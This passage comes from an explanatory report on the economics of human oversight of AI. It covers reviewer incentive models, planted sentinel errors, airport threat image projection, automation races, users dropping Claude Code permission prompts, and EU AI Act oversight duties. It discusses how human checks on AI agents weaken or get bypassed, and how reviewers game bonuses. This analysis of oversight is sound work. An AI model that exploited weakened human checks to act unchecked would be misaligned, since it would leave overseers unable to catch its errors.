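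*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses a model that makes the cost of human checking easy to calculate. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which the company can't observe. In the simplest version, the reviewer catches an error with probability *e*, and the effort costs them e²/2, so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, which has probability p(1 − e).

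If the company pays a reward *R* for each correct output, the reviewer can expect

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

More effort raises the reviewer's expected reward at the rate *Rp* and their cost at the rate *e*, so the reviewer stops at *e* = *Rp*. To keep effort at 0.5, the company must offer a reward of 5 when the AI errs one time in 10, 50 when it errs one time in 100, and 500 when it errs one time in 1,000. If the units are dollars, this effort costs the reviewer 12.5 cents per output. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the company pays an average of nearly $500 per output for it, because it pays the reward for every correct output, including those the AI got right by itself.

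Yin and colleagues also prove that if pay depends only on which outputs turn out to be correct, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort must grow without bound as *p* falls. This theorem covers ordinary spot checks, bonuses for high overall accuracy, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. The guaranteed growth is slow, though. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the minimum expected pay is proportional to log(1/p), which only triples as errors fall from one in ten to one in 1,000, while the simple reward rises a hundredfold.

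The theorem assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If the company could fine the clerk $500 for each wrong payment, effort would again be 0.5 at an error rate of one in 1,000. The expected fine would be 25 cents per payment, so a wage of 37.5 cents would cover both the fine and the effort. But few people would take a job where one mistake costs the wages from 1,333 payments. The threat of dismissal works like a fine, but the clerk can lose no more than the job is worth to them.

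The proof also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A company that could change the rule as its AI improved might instead pay for long runs of perfect work. By the same arithmetic, a bonus of $824 for each batch of 1,000 payments without a mistake would sustain the same effort for about 50 cents per payment. But the company would need to know that all 1,000 payments were right before awarding the bonus, and a clerk who learned of one mistake would have no reason to check the rest of the batch.

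### What companies may do instead

Bastani and Cachon predict three responses, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Companies may limit or delay their adoption of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues' formula can produce all three. Suppose a mistake that nobody catches costs $10,000, and the company can either pay for full effort (e = 1), which catches every error, or have no reviewer:

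| AI's error rate | Cost per output with a fully careful reviewer | Cost per output with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $10 |
| 0.01% | $10,000 | $1 |

A company whose AI errs 10% of the time should pay for a reviewer, at $10 per output. Upgrading to an AI with a 1% error rate would raise the cost to about $100 per output, with or without a reviewer, so the company has a reason to delay the upgrade or choose the worse AI. An upgrade saves money only if it brings the error rate below 0.1%, and at that point it is cheapest to have no reviewer.

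Some field evidence suggests that people pay more attention when the AI is weaker. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés with AI help. Harvard D3 reports that recruiters with a lower-quality AI were less likely, on average, to select its recommended candidate automatically. That alone doesn't justify buying a worse AI, because the extra attention has to make up for the extra errors.

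Knowledge at Wharton suggests that it is better to have an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If the payments agent makes one error in 1,000, but all its errors are in a recognizable 1% of invoices, its error rate on those invoices is one in ten. A reward of $5 on those invoices is enough to keep effort there at 0.5.

A company might also keep the reviewer but stop paying for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose careful work takes 10 units of effort and always succeeds, while acceptable work takes 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the company pays only for success, it must offer 20 to make careful work worthwhile, because the extra 20 percentage points in the chance of being paid have to make up for 4 more units of effort.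 If AI reduces the effort to 8 and 2, the difference grows to 6 and the company must offer 30, even though both kinds of work have become easier.

If a success is worth 100 to the company, AI lowers its profit from careful work from 80 to 70. It raises the profit from acceptable work, where the company only has to cover the employee's effort, from 74 to 78. The company then switches to asking for acceptable work. The employee loses a surplus of 10, and the company makes 78 instead of the 80 it made before AI. Fahn and colleagues show that employees may adopt AI on their own even when this leaves both sides worse off. A reviewer whose job changes in this way is still formally in the loop but checks less carefully.

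### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch errors that the company has planted. They call these planted errors sentinel tasks, and a company can use them to test or reward attention. Suppose 5% of the payments the clerk sees contain planted errors, and the clerk earns $10 for correcting one. The expected bonus per payment is 0.05 × 10 × e, so extra effort now earns 50 cents per unit and the clerk chooses e = 0.5. The company pays an average bonus of 25 cents per payment, on top of any basic wage. None of these amounts depends on the agent's own error rate.

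This makes careful checking affordable for each payment, but the cost of catching each genuine error still rises as the agent becomes more reliable. In a month of 4,000 payments, the company would plant 200 errors, while an agent that errs one time in 1,000 would make about four of its own. The clerk would catch about 100 planted errors and two genuine ones, so the company would pay $1,000 in bonuses, or $500 per genuine error caught. If the agent erred one time in 10,000, each genuine error caught would cost about $5,000. The company would also have to pay for the practice that keeps the clerk's skill steady, which Bauer calculates takes up a larger share of cases as failures get rarer.

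The clerk must also be unable to recognize the plants without checking. In the model, effort on a genuine payment equals the bonus times the chance the clerk gives of that payment being a plant. A clerk who puts that chance at 4% instead of 5% makes an effort of 0.4, but one who can always spot the plants makes none on genuine payments. Yin and colleagues simulated the milder case and found that their method still beat the alternatives. But the simulated workers follow the formula by design, so the result doesn't show how real reviewers would behave.

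A company can create planted errors by altering the AI's output or by reusing the AI's past mistakes. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk, but reviewers may learn to recognize them. Past mistakes are realistic because the AI made them, but the company can reuse only those that somebody noticed, so reviewers get no practice at catching the kinds that everyone has missed.

The bonus can also encourage false alarms. In the model, the reviewer has to supply the right answer, but a clerk who only has to click "reject" could collect every bonus by rejecting everything. The company could require the clerk to supply the correct amount or bank details before it pays the bonus. It could also charge for false alarms, though that would make the clerk hesitate to report genuine doubts.

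Planted errors also cause delays. The company must hold each approved payment long enough to remove any planted errors the clerk let through. The clerk may also spend ten minutes on the phone about bank details that the company made up for a supplier.

### False guns in real luggage

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their X-ray systems add stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags, then show security officers whether they caught the false item. Many countries require this. Officers usually don't earn a bonus for catching these items, but under EU rules, those at many airports who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

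*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of the false items. That is far above the 13.6% of testers who blocked Anthropic's dangerous command, but the jobs are very different. The officers are trained to search, know that false items will be planted, and examine the image themselves instead of checking a machine's answer.

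The false items were also often unconvincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of those of bags. Officers who recognize the fakes this way might score well on the test and still miss a real weapon.

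Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because two thirds of the images looked realistic. But their study measured realism, not whether planting images helps officers find real weapons. There is good reason to expect that it does. People detect fewer targets when targets are rare, and planted images make them more common. They also give officers regular feedback, which officers would otherwise almost never get. Both effects could help even a reviewer who earns no bonus.

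### Bonuses for working independently

Another approach is to pay people extra for solving a case without the AI's answer. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. They could accept the AI's answer for each photograph or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the photograph themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for classifying photographs themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

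| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly changed people's behaviour but barely changed their overall accuracy. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people were better than the AI. But it also increased mental effort and slowed people down, so they finished with about one fewer correct image each than the group without a bonus.

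Some people also gamed the bonuses by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. With a bonus on every image, people who chose "solve" gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time, compared with 17% without a bonus. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, because people with the bonus also solved many images that the AI had classified correctly. But several participants admitted they had copied the AI's answer for the money. A planted error is harder to game this way, because copying the AI's answer always loses the bonus.

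### When people overrate the AI

So far the reviewer has known exactly how reliable the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who may misjudge its reliability. Each worker divides a fixed number of hours between projects. The worker spends some time setting up each project, the AI attempts it, and the worker reviews the result for as long as seems worthwhile. If the AI fails, a longer review is more likely to fix the problem.

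Suppose each project takes an hour to set up and an hour's review fixes 63% of the AI's failures. Qi and Wang's formulas then give these results for a 40-hour week:

| AI's true success rate | What the worker believes | Review per project | Projects | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 hours | 18.6 | 12.7 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.96 hours | 20.4 | 13.0 |
| 25% | 50% | None | 40 | 10.0 |
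| 25% | 25% | 0.71 hours | 23.4 | 14.8 |

The worker who thinks the better AI succeeds half the time stops reviewing and starts as many projects as possible, but three quarters of them fail. This worker completes fewer successful projects than with the weaker AI or no AI at all. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. Profit can fall even faster than output, because the company pays to run the AI on 40 projects instead of 23. Underrating the AI is less harmful because it only slows the gains from a better AI.

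Unlike the contracting paradox, this one disappears if workers learn how good the AI is. Qi and Wang also suggest charging workers part of the cost of running the AI, so that they start fewer projects and take more care over each. Their paper doesn't test the model on real workers, but people do misjudge AI tools. In a 2025 trial they cite, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI and still believed it had saved them time. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) finds that more AI assistance can also lower productivity if it affects how people's skills develop.

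### Does professional pride change the calculation?

Accountants and nurses don't check things only for a bonus. They can also take pride in the work, and how this changes Yin and colleagues' formula depends on what they are proud of. If a clerk takes pride in catching errors, and each catch is worth *v* to them, effort becomes (R + v)p, which still falls with the error rate. At one error in 1,000, a catch would have to be worth $500 to the clerk to replace the bonus entirely. That is a lot for an invoice, though perhaps not for a nurse who might prevent a death. If the clerk instead takes pride in having checked properly, whether or not there was an error to find, some effort remains however rare errors become.

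Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but gives no measurements. The claim is more convincing for reviewers who take pride in results than for those who take pride in careful work. But pay and pride can't remove the limits on even a conscientious reviewer's attention.

Employers can influence how much people care. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models whether a firm should give the final decision to a person or an AI. A firm may do better to leave the person in charge even when the AI would decide better, because authority motivates people to pay attention, as Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* explains. A clerk who can halt the payments agent has more reason to read the invoices than one whose rejections go back into the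 queue.

Working with AI may also weaken this motivation. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which working with AI often improved people's performance but could reduce their interest in the work. The tutors who reviewed the statistics assistant lost interest partly because they couldn't see that their feedback changed anything. Regularly planting errors could help by showing reviewers that they can find mistakes, unless they come to see the planted errors as traps.

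## Do designs that keep people in the work survive competition?

Practice time, planted errors and a clerk with real authority all cost money, and a rival that does without them can charge less. A design that keeps people in the work is stable under competition if a company using it would not gain by replacing those people with AI, given what its rivals do. (In game theory, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone is a Nash equilibrium.) A design can produce better results and still disappear if the company paying for it receives too little of the benefit.

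### Who gains from the clerk's check?

Suppose several companies process invoices for small businesses using the same agent. The agent gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and each wrong payment loses $1,000. Having a clerk review a payment costs 50 cents and catches nine errors in ten, so each review prevents an average loss of 90 cents. The review is worthwhile for a company and its customers taken together. But if the company bears only 40% of the loss and its customers bear the rest, the review saves the company only 36 cents, so the company makes more money without the clerk. It would have to bear at least 56% of the loss for the review to pay for itself.

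Requiring approval also puts a design at a competitive disadvantage because the agent has to wait for a person. The contracting paradox is a further disadvantage, since the pay needed to keep a reviewer alert rises as the AI improves.

Customers might, however, pay for the check. It saves them 54 cents per payment, and the company needs only 14 cents more to break even, so a surcharge of 20 cents would leave both better off. But customers would have to know how often the agent errs and believe that the clerk reads the invoices. A rival could advertise "human-reviewed" payments and hire someone to approve them without reading the invoices.

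The clerk may also know things that the agent doesn't, such as which orders colleagues made by phone. In that case, dropping the clerk makes the service cheaper but worse. How long such an advantage lasts is uncertain, and chess teams that paired people with engines lost their advantage over engines alone as the engines improved.

### A race that costs every firm money

Economists have mostly studied a different cost that automation imposes on others. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces what they can spend at other firms. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask whether firms that foresee this would automate less.

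The model has an industry of identical firms, each deciding what share of its jobs to automate. If the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3 per job, automating a job saves 0.7. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the unrecovered 70% on the industry's products, so each automated job reduces the industry's sales by 0.35. Fitting AI to a job also has an extra cost, called friction, which rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to automate to 1 for the hardest.

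If the firms decided together, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop when friction used up the remaining saving, at 35% of jobs. A firm deciding alone, as one of *N* rivals, bears only its share of the lost sales. It stops at

share automated = 0.7 − 0.35/N.

A monopolist would automate 35% of its jobs, two rivals would each automate 52.5%, and with many rivals the share approaches 70%. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales.

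The formulas also give each firm's profit when there are many rivals. The figures are percentages of a wage for each original job, compared with a world where nobody automates:

| | Rivals automate 35% | Rivals automate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6 | −6 |
| This firm automates 70% | +12 | 0 |

Whatever its rivals do, a firm earns 6 more by automating 70% than by stopping at 35%. Once all the firms have automated 70%, they are exactly as profitable as they were before any of them bought AI, and workers' total income has fallen by 49%, instead of the 25% it would have fallen if they had all stopped at 35%. Every firm can foresee this outcome, shown in the bottom-right cell, and still earns more by automating 70%. Each firm would therefore have a reason to break a voluntary agreement to stop at 35%.

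Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, since neither alters what a firm gains from automating one more job. A tax of 0.35 on each automated job would bring many rivals back to 35%. Retraining would also help. If displaced workers found new jobs at their old wages, the conflict between firms would disappear, and if they found better-paid ones, firms would automate too little.

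The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, which few accounts clerks do. If the share were 5%, the firms would jointly choose 66.5%, barely below the 70% they choose as rivals. A large share is more plausible if the "industry" is most of the economy, but then the basic model's assumption that owners spend none of their profits there matters more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption in an extension and report that the distortion remains. Their argument shows that rational firms can automate more than is good for them, but not that firms are doing so by much.

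### Keeping people can also sustain itself

In that model, a firm gains from automating no matter what its rivals do. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) start from the same link between wages and sales but reach a less gloomy result because they treat human teams differently. They model local service businesses, such as law offices and design studios, that all already use AI. A firm with a full team of specialists can charge more and keeps more of each dollar after paying the AI supplier. But it pays the team's salaries whether business is good or bad, whereas AI fees rise and fall with the number of client jobs. A team is therefore worth having only if the market is large enough.

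Suppose a design studio with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales and pays $30,000 a month in salaries. An automated studio keeps 60 cents and pays $10,000. If every local firm keeps its team, each sells $105,000 a month. If every firm automates, payrolls shrink by $20,000 per firm. Half of that money would have gone to local services, so sales fall to $95,000. Monthly profits, in thousands of dollars, are then:

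| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | 54 | 46 |
| This firm automates | 53 | 47 |

These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the model's equations when outside investors own the firms. Both outcomes are stable because a studio loses $1,000 a month if it automates while other firms keep their teams, or if it rebuilds its team while the others stay automated. Every studio earns $7,000 more when all the firms have teams than when all are automated. Banerjee and Wang call the automated outcome a big push in reverse, after an older theory in which factories become profitable only when many open at once and their workers buy one another's products.

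When firms reorganize at different times, the outcome can depend on what they expect. Starting from the same number of surviving teams, firms rebuild if they expect the market to grow and automate if they expect it to shrink, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

A temporary payment can therefore achieve what takes a permanent tax in the other model. Automated firms would pay into a fund for firms that keep teams, much as carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. In the example, a team pays for itself once more than half the firms have one, not counting the cost of rebuilding it. Banerjee and Wang's scheme ends once all the teams are back, because the larger market then sustains them. But if the payments start too late and too few teams survive, recruiting and training new ones costs more than it is worth, and the best policy is to let automation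 continue.

The hopeful outcome can also be fragile. In the studio example, both situations are stable only if an automated firm keeps between about 59 and 61 cents per dollar. Below that range, every firm keeps its team anyway. If better AI lets an automated firm keep 65 cents, automating pays even when all the others have teams, and a temporary payment can't fix that. The range is wider where local wages fund more of the firms' sales. Neither model has been fitted to data on real firms, so a government can't use them to decide whether its service industry needs a permanent tax, a temporary payment or nothing.

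### The expensive last few percent

A firm may also keep people because replacing them completely costs too much. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues observe in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) that AI accuracy improves predictably with more data and computing power, but that each further gain costs more than the last. The cheapest arrangement is often to use a fairly accurate AI and have people do the rest of the work.

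A simplified version shows why. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on staff for a task. An AI that fails on a share *e* of cases costs $1,000/*e* a year, and staff handle the failures for $100,000 × *e*:

| AI's failure rate | Yearly cost if one company pays for the AI | Yearly cost each if 100 companies share it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20,000 | $10,100 |
| 1% | $101,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000,100 | $10,100 |

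A company paying for its own AI should stop improving it at a 10% failure rate and keep staff to handle the remaining one case in ten. If 100 companies share the cost, they should continue until the failure rate is 1%, which still leaves some work for people, but a tenth as much.

Li and colleagues estimated these trade-offs for computer vision, using 420 tasks and a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work. For firms acting alone, automation was worthwhile for about 11% of the pay that goes to such tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. When many firms shared one system, the worthwhile share rose sharply, and firms that adopted AI typically left people only a small part of the work. They emphasize that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. But the large language models behind today's agents already serve millions of customers, so they are more like the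 shared system than one used by a single firm.

Mixing automated and human work can also produce better results than using either everywhere. In *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta simulated this with data from 2019, in which people and an AI classified the same 100 images. Compared with one person per image, leaving everything to the AI raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, and giving every person the AI's advice raised it by 11.7. Letting the AI handle the images that were easy for it, and assigning several people to each of the hardest, raised accuracy by 19.5 points with the same total amount of human work. But in cases where the AI was stronger than people, the mixture gained 25.6 points and the AI alone gained 25.9. A company in that position would get no extra accuracy from paying people to do the work. Automation looks better still if the people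 it frees can do something valuable elsewhere.

### From lost jobs to lost oversight

These economic models cover jobs, demand and costs, but none includes a person who catches an AI's mistakes. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, AI does each job as well as a person, so there are no mistakes to catch. Banerjee and Wang mention verification as one reason clients pay more for a team, but their model doesn't separate it from other kinds of quality. In Li and colleagues' model, the people who remain do the work that AI leaves over, such as the hardest 1% of invoices, and don't check the rest.

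Applying the models to oversight therefore takes a further argument. The clerk's check has the same structure as the lost-sales problem, since a company saves the whole cost of checking but may bear only part of the harm from missed errors. But the effect of competition could differ. A firm's share of lost demand shrinks as the number of rivals grows, while its share of the harm from a wrong payment depends on its contracts, its reputation and the law. If customers can see the errors and have many rivals to switch to, competition could make a company more careful.

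The supply of skilled reviewers is a closer match. A company that stops training beginners saves their salaries at once, but the later shortage of experienced people is shared by every company that would have hired them. The more companies there are, the less the shortage affects the one that cut back. This could also produce two stable outcomes, as in *The Reverse Big Push*. If most companies employ reviewers, there are training courses, experienced candidates and clients who expect a proper review. If the others had dropped human review, a company that wanted to restore it alone would have to create all of these. The argument is plausible, but these models don't test it.

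A firm that replaces half its staff with agents could also keep more human oversight than one that retains everyone. That could happen if the first firm paid its remaining staff to examine the riskiest actions carefully, while the second gave its staff no time to check anything.

### Is imitating people a trap?

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI which imitates people tends to replace them, and that workers who are easy to replace lose economic and political bargaining power. He called this a trap because those workers may then be unable to change a course that leaves them poorer. If AI instead extends what people can do, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the gains.

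Brynjolfsson argues that incentives too strongly favour building machines that imitate people. Researchers measure progress against human performance, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new one, and the US taxes income from labour more heavily than income from capital. Society may also lose out, because most economic progress has come from doing new things. Automating every job in ancient Greece, for example, would have made pottery plentiful but would not have produced vaccines.

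Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one task can widen the opportunities of people who do others. Navigation software, for example, automated the route-finding that London taxi drivers spent years learning. This made the drivers' skill less valuable but let many people without it earn money by driving. They conclude that policymakers should look at who gains and loses from a technology rather than whether it copies a human task.

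Evidence from coding agents gives the reply some support. Anthropic finds in its usage data that success with these agents depends on how well people understand the problem they want to solve, whether or not they have trained as programmers. Experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. An accountant can therefore build software that once required a developer, although the agent does the developer's work.

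The reply is convincing about people's opportunities to work but less reassuring about their ability to oversee the AI. A driver who never learned the streets can work, but is less likely to notice when the map is wrong. The accountant may notice an implausible total but miss that the program exposes customers' passwords. Brynjolfsson's point about bargaining power also applies to oversight, because employees who are hard to replace can more easily demand the time to check things properly.

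### How users abandoned permission prompts

Claude Code's permission prompts are a human check that people could drop without penalty, and users began to drop them before Anthropic did. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off, and the share of active command-line users with their own rules for skipping them was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

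The agent's longest unattended runs had been growing too, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The typical stretch of work without human intervention stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in 1,000 stretches went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A prompt halfway through a 45-minute run can waste most of it if the user is away.

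On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so that their administrators had time to review the change. In October the company announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same three plans. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also had an automatic review mode by then, so programmers who disliked approval prompts had an alternative. Anthropic doesn't say it was losing customers to Codex.

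Anthropic reports that one customer, Gusto, switched to automatic approval because tiresome prompts were leading its engineers to turn off permission checks entirely. Gusto's realistic alternative to an automatic reviewer was therefore no check at all. Anthropic also reports that another customer, Nuro, uses automatic approval to run research agents overnight and reviews their finished code in the morning.

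Anthropic reports that business users who adopted automatic approval shipped about 25% more code changes. The company describes no controlled comparison, and the busiest programmers may have switched first. More code changes also don't necessarily make a product more valuable. But a manager who believed in even a 5% gain would struggle to justify keeping the approval prompts, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only about one dangerous command in seven.

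The prompts failed the test of stability, but they were a poor example of complementarity because a person's veto had added almost nothing to the automatic reviewer's catch rate. Their decline is good evidence that a weak human check won't survive when it slows people down, but little evidence about a strong one. Users still reject many of the agent's plans, which suggests they will keep a checkpoint where they expect to change something.

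### Where clients pay for a person

A field experiment in professional services provides some contrary evidence. Yang and colleagues (2026), cited by Banerjee and Wang, found that clients relied more on a service, and got more value from it, when a human specialist stayed in the loop than when AI worked alone. Clients could have relied on it more because they found a human presence reassuring, but the greater value is harder to explain that way. That value gives a firm a commercial reason to keep the specialist. For the design to survive competition, the advantage would have to last as AI improves, and clients would have to keep paying enough to cover the specialist's salary.

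Statistics on Claude use give mixed evidence about whether people stay involved in the work. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77% of companies' use through Anthropic's programming interface followed automation patterns, often with the whole task handed over. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reported that 52% of Claude conversations in a different sample, from November 2025, counted as augmentation. The first figure covers software that businesses build on Claude, whereas conversations naturally involve more back-and-forth. "Augmentation" also describes how a person interacted with the AI, which doesn't show that they did better work or checked anything.

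### What 58 companies said they did

Interviews that Anthropic published in November 2026 give more detail about employers' choices. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers held 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. They chose the companies for variety, so the proportions don't represent the economy. The researchers also work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

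Most interviewees said that AI was useful mainly because it increased output. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while ten said they were hiring more. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. About a third of the reductions came from not replacing people who resigned.

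Companies also decided they needed fewer people in jobs that consist of checking. One deployed an agent to compare documents with its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. Neely points out that junior analysts learn what to question in the results by writing and defending such queries. Both companies avoided hiring overseers rather than dismissing them, which attracts less attention and meets less resistance.

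Other companies moved people into work that requires more judgement. Faisal reports that some reassigned staff to work that AI had turned into a bottleneck, including code review, sales judgement and strategic decisions. Some gave one employee responsibility for a whole process, which could help that person notice when a step goes wrong. It isn't clear from the interviews whether the reassigned reviewers had enough time to review, or how many errors anyone caught.

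The document reviewers and the code reviewers may have fared differently because their work differs. A company can specify how to check a document against written rules, so an agent can do the checking. Reviewing code often requires knowing what the program is for and what else depends on it. If that is the explanation, code reviewers are safe only until agents have that knowledge too.

### When complementary designs last

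A company will keep a person in the work without outside pressure if the person adds more value than they cost and the company receives enough of that value. The company can benefit directly, by avoiding losses it would have to bear, or through customers who pay more. Customers will pay more only if they can tell whether reviewers are really checking or just clicking through, perhaps because an independent auditor plants errors and publishes how many the reviewers catch. Where none of this holds, somebody outside the market has to pay for the check or require it by law.

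The payments company can apply this to each kind of check. Using the earlier figures for ranking prompts, each check costs 50 cents. Checking a change of bank details saves an average of $90, so the company would keep that check even if it bore only 1% of the loss. Checking a payment to a new supplier saves an average of $1.80, so the company would keep that check if it bore at least 28% of the loss. Checking the electricity bill saves an average of half a cent, so the company should drop that check even if it bears the whole loss.

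These answers change as the agent improves. If its error rate on changed bank details fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, the check would save 90 cents instead of $90. The check would still save more than it cost, but a company that bore less than 56% of the loss would now save money by dropping it.

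## Can laws and liability keep people in the loop?

A company that bears too little of the loss saves money by dropping its clerk, unless the law forbids it. In the last section's example, reviewing a payment costs the company 50 cents and saves it 36 cents and its customers 54. If the law requires every company to review its payments, no company can undercut its rivals by skipping the review. Each can raise its price by 14 cents to cover the shortfall, and customers still save 40 cents. Unlike a tax on automated jobs, this rule leaves companies free to automate everything except the review.

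If a rule instead requires only a person's presence, a company could comply by paying someone 5 cents per payment to click "approve" without reading. Careful review costs its rival a net 14 cents, so the careless company keeps a 9-cent advantage, and its customers pay for a review that catches nothing. To remove that advantage, the expected penalty for careless review has to exceed 9 cents per payment, or $90,000 a year for a company that makes a million payments a year. If a regulator inspects one company in ten each year, the fine must exceed $900,000. The inspector must also be able to tell the two companies apart when both have a clerk's name on every approval.

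### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a person's presence, but only for "high-risk" systems. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* describes two kinds: systems that are safety components of products or otherwise fall under EU product-safety law, and systems used in eight listed areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the courts. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the payments agent probably isn't, because paying suppliers isn't in a listed area.

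The Act divides the duties between providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build the means of oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose suitable overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Together the two articles cover most of what the clerk in the first section lacked:

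| What an overseer needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Attention | The provider enables overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias |
| Independent information | Overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output, but the Act doesn't mention a separate source to check it against |
| Skill | The deployer picks people with the necessary competence and training |
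| Time | Nothing explicit, though "necessary support" might include it |
| Authority | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system safely |
| A reason to make the effort | Nothing explicit |

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness is a weak remedy if, as Parasuraman and Manzey concluded, training and instructions don't prevent the bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) call the division of responsibility for it asymmetric. Providers have to make awareness possible, but deployers decide how many cases an overseer handles in an hour, and Article 26 leaves them free to organize their own staff. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organizational chart and assume it proves they have human oversight.

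Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so that neither relies on the other. But in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, the requirement doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for the eight listed areas were due to apply on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. It cited late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened a separate duty on staff training, so companies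 must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

Systems already on the market before those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore install a hiring system in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14, while a rival that bought a new one a month later would have to. Frequent updates may bring many older systems under the rules. Until then, the law lacks its main advantage over voluntary restraint, which is that it binds all rivals equally.

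### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that most people can't do what such policies ask of them, such as recognizing when to overrule an algorithm. The promise of oversight can then do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty system that an agency might otherwise have had to abandon, and by letting the agency and its supplier shift responsibility to the official who signed the decision. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks for AI agents list what overseers must do but contain little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision.

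Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. For a system that flags benefit fraud, the agency might have caseworkers use the algorithm on a sample of old cases with known outcomes, then compare their decisions with the algorithm's and with those of caseworkers who didn't have it.

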